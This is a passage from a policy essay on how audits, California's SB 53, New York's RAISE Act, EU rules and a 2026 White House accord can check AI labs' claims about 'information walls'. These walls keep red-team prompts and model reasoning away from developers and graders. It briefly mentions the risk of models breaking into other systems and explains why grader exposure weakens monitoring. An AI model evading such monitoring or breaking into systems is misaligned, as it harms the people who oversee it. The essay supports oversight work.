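According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments usually happen under private contracts, and developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who did the assessment. A lab could commission checks of three walls and announce only the result for the one that held.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that the board receive the full report and the public receive a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The full report should list anything the auditor didn't examine and why, including any refusal of access. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do. As another safeguard, she can write down her tests, and what would count as passing them, before she sees any results.

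They would also let companies correct factual errors and fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a safety control that has to work tomorrow, but a later fix can't make a false claim about the past true. If developers could open the prompts from March to June, the claim that the wall held all year is false even if the lab closed the folder in July, and the published summary should still report the leak.

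Even a candid lab may withhold an important fact, as OpenAI did when Redwood reviewed its account of graders that had seen a model's reasoning. If the missing fact is a number, the auditor can at least state how her conclusion would change if that number were ten times larger.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), signed into law on 29 September 2025, can make a lab's promise about an information wall enforceable, though it has no specific rules on such walls. It regulates how AI companies handle catastrophic risk, roughly defined as the chance of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

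According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework and to post a report before releasing a new frontier model. They must also send risk assessments to the state's emergency services office and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must follow their own frameworks. If one of these labs commits in its framework to never showing red-team prompts to the staff who develop its models, a leak could therefore put the lab in breach of the law.

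SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Brundage and colleagues think a single AAL-2 audit might cost about that much, so the fine alone won't deter a large lab. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a lab that had carefully tested its graders and missed a fault would have a much better defence than one that had never tested them.

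Employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over staff or the power to investigate. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation, so they don't have to be right. The company must tell staff about these rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice.

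Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law requires them to update the person who made the report every month and their officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses.

These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a red teamer, but it may not include an engineer who maintains storage and finds the prompts in a training folder. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer if she reports a breach of SB 53.

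The burden of proof is the most useful part for anyone who suspects that a safety report affected their pay. An employee who sues has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. In a case like Aschenbrenner's, with two plausible explanations and few comparable employees, the company may well lose because it has to prove its explanation. Labs therefore have a reason to record why they made each pay decision when they make it.

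### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure by large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes the act as broadly similar to SB 53, with a duty to publish a safety framework.

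New York's RAISE Act is weaker than SB 53 for checking walls. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Employees can still use New York's general whistleblower law. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, but a red-team prompt in a training file probably wouldn't count as one.

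New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the office will have the power to make rules. It could conceivably require labs to give more detail about how they protect their tests. The department has dealt with this sort of problem before, when it fined Barclays over attempts to identify the writer of an anonymous letter.

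### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information. These powers let the Commission see more than a lab chooses to publish, but it still has to know which records to request.

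A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Its eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing whether its handling of the most serious risks is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does this. An internal audit function would be an obvious choice, and it could include the walls that keep safety tests reliable in its audit plan.

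The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a reporter's name and any information from which someone could deduce it, and OpenAI's European appendix takes its wording from this protection. Each country decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. In a retaliation case, an employee must show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the two are connected unless the employer proves otherwise, so she has less to prove at the start than she would in California.

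### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls over its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

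The companies agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that by 31 December 2026 they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

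The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. They could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own advice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping auditing and consulting strictly separate. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

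It isn't clear how many information walls the auditors will examine. The accord's controls concern what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including the risk that they break into other systems. An auditor could reasonably check whether graders see a model's reasoning, since that affects how well the lab can monitor it. She could also ask whether developers have seen the prompts behind a safety score. Anonymous reporting and pay seem to fall outside the accord's terms, unless a company chooses to include them.

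The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors will report to the board committees, so the public may never read what they find. But a director who receives a written report of a leak will find it harder to deny later that she was told.

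### Checking from outside

Someone with no access can start by saving every version of a lab's statements. A reader who looked only at Google's latest model card wouldn't have known that an earlier one named the red teamers' department. SB 53 makes such comparisons easier, because when large developers materially change their frameworks, they have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but generally have to say what kind of information they removed and why.

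Comparing statements written for different readers also helps. A model card might describe a wall in one vague sentence, while the safety framework names the team responsible and a reply to a legislator mentions an exception. Such differences can be innocent, since different departments may have written the documents. But if the framework says that developers "cannot" see the prompts and the card says only that they "do not", the reader has reason to ask the lab about the difference.

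Court filings can contain emails and testimony that a company would not otherwise release. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, so exhibits and sworn answers are better evidence. The date and the exact question matter, because a truthful answer about March does not show what happened in April.

An outsider can also ask the lab a precise question, such as "Between March and August, could anyone who chose training data for this model open the red team's transcripts?" If the lab answers no, it has made a claim that someone could disprove with logs, a later audit or a former employee's account. A vaguer question, such as "Do you keep red teaming separate?", lets the lab answer with general reassurance. A refusal to answer isn't evidence of a leak, because the lab may dislike answering questions about security.

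Readers of a lab's published audit summary can check it for the assurance level, the period covered, the systems left out and who chose the samples. If the summary includes the statement "no issues were identified" but none of these details, the reader can't tell whether the auditor read 3,000 grader inputs or a single policy document.
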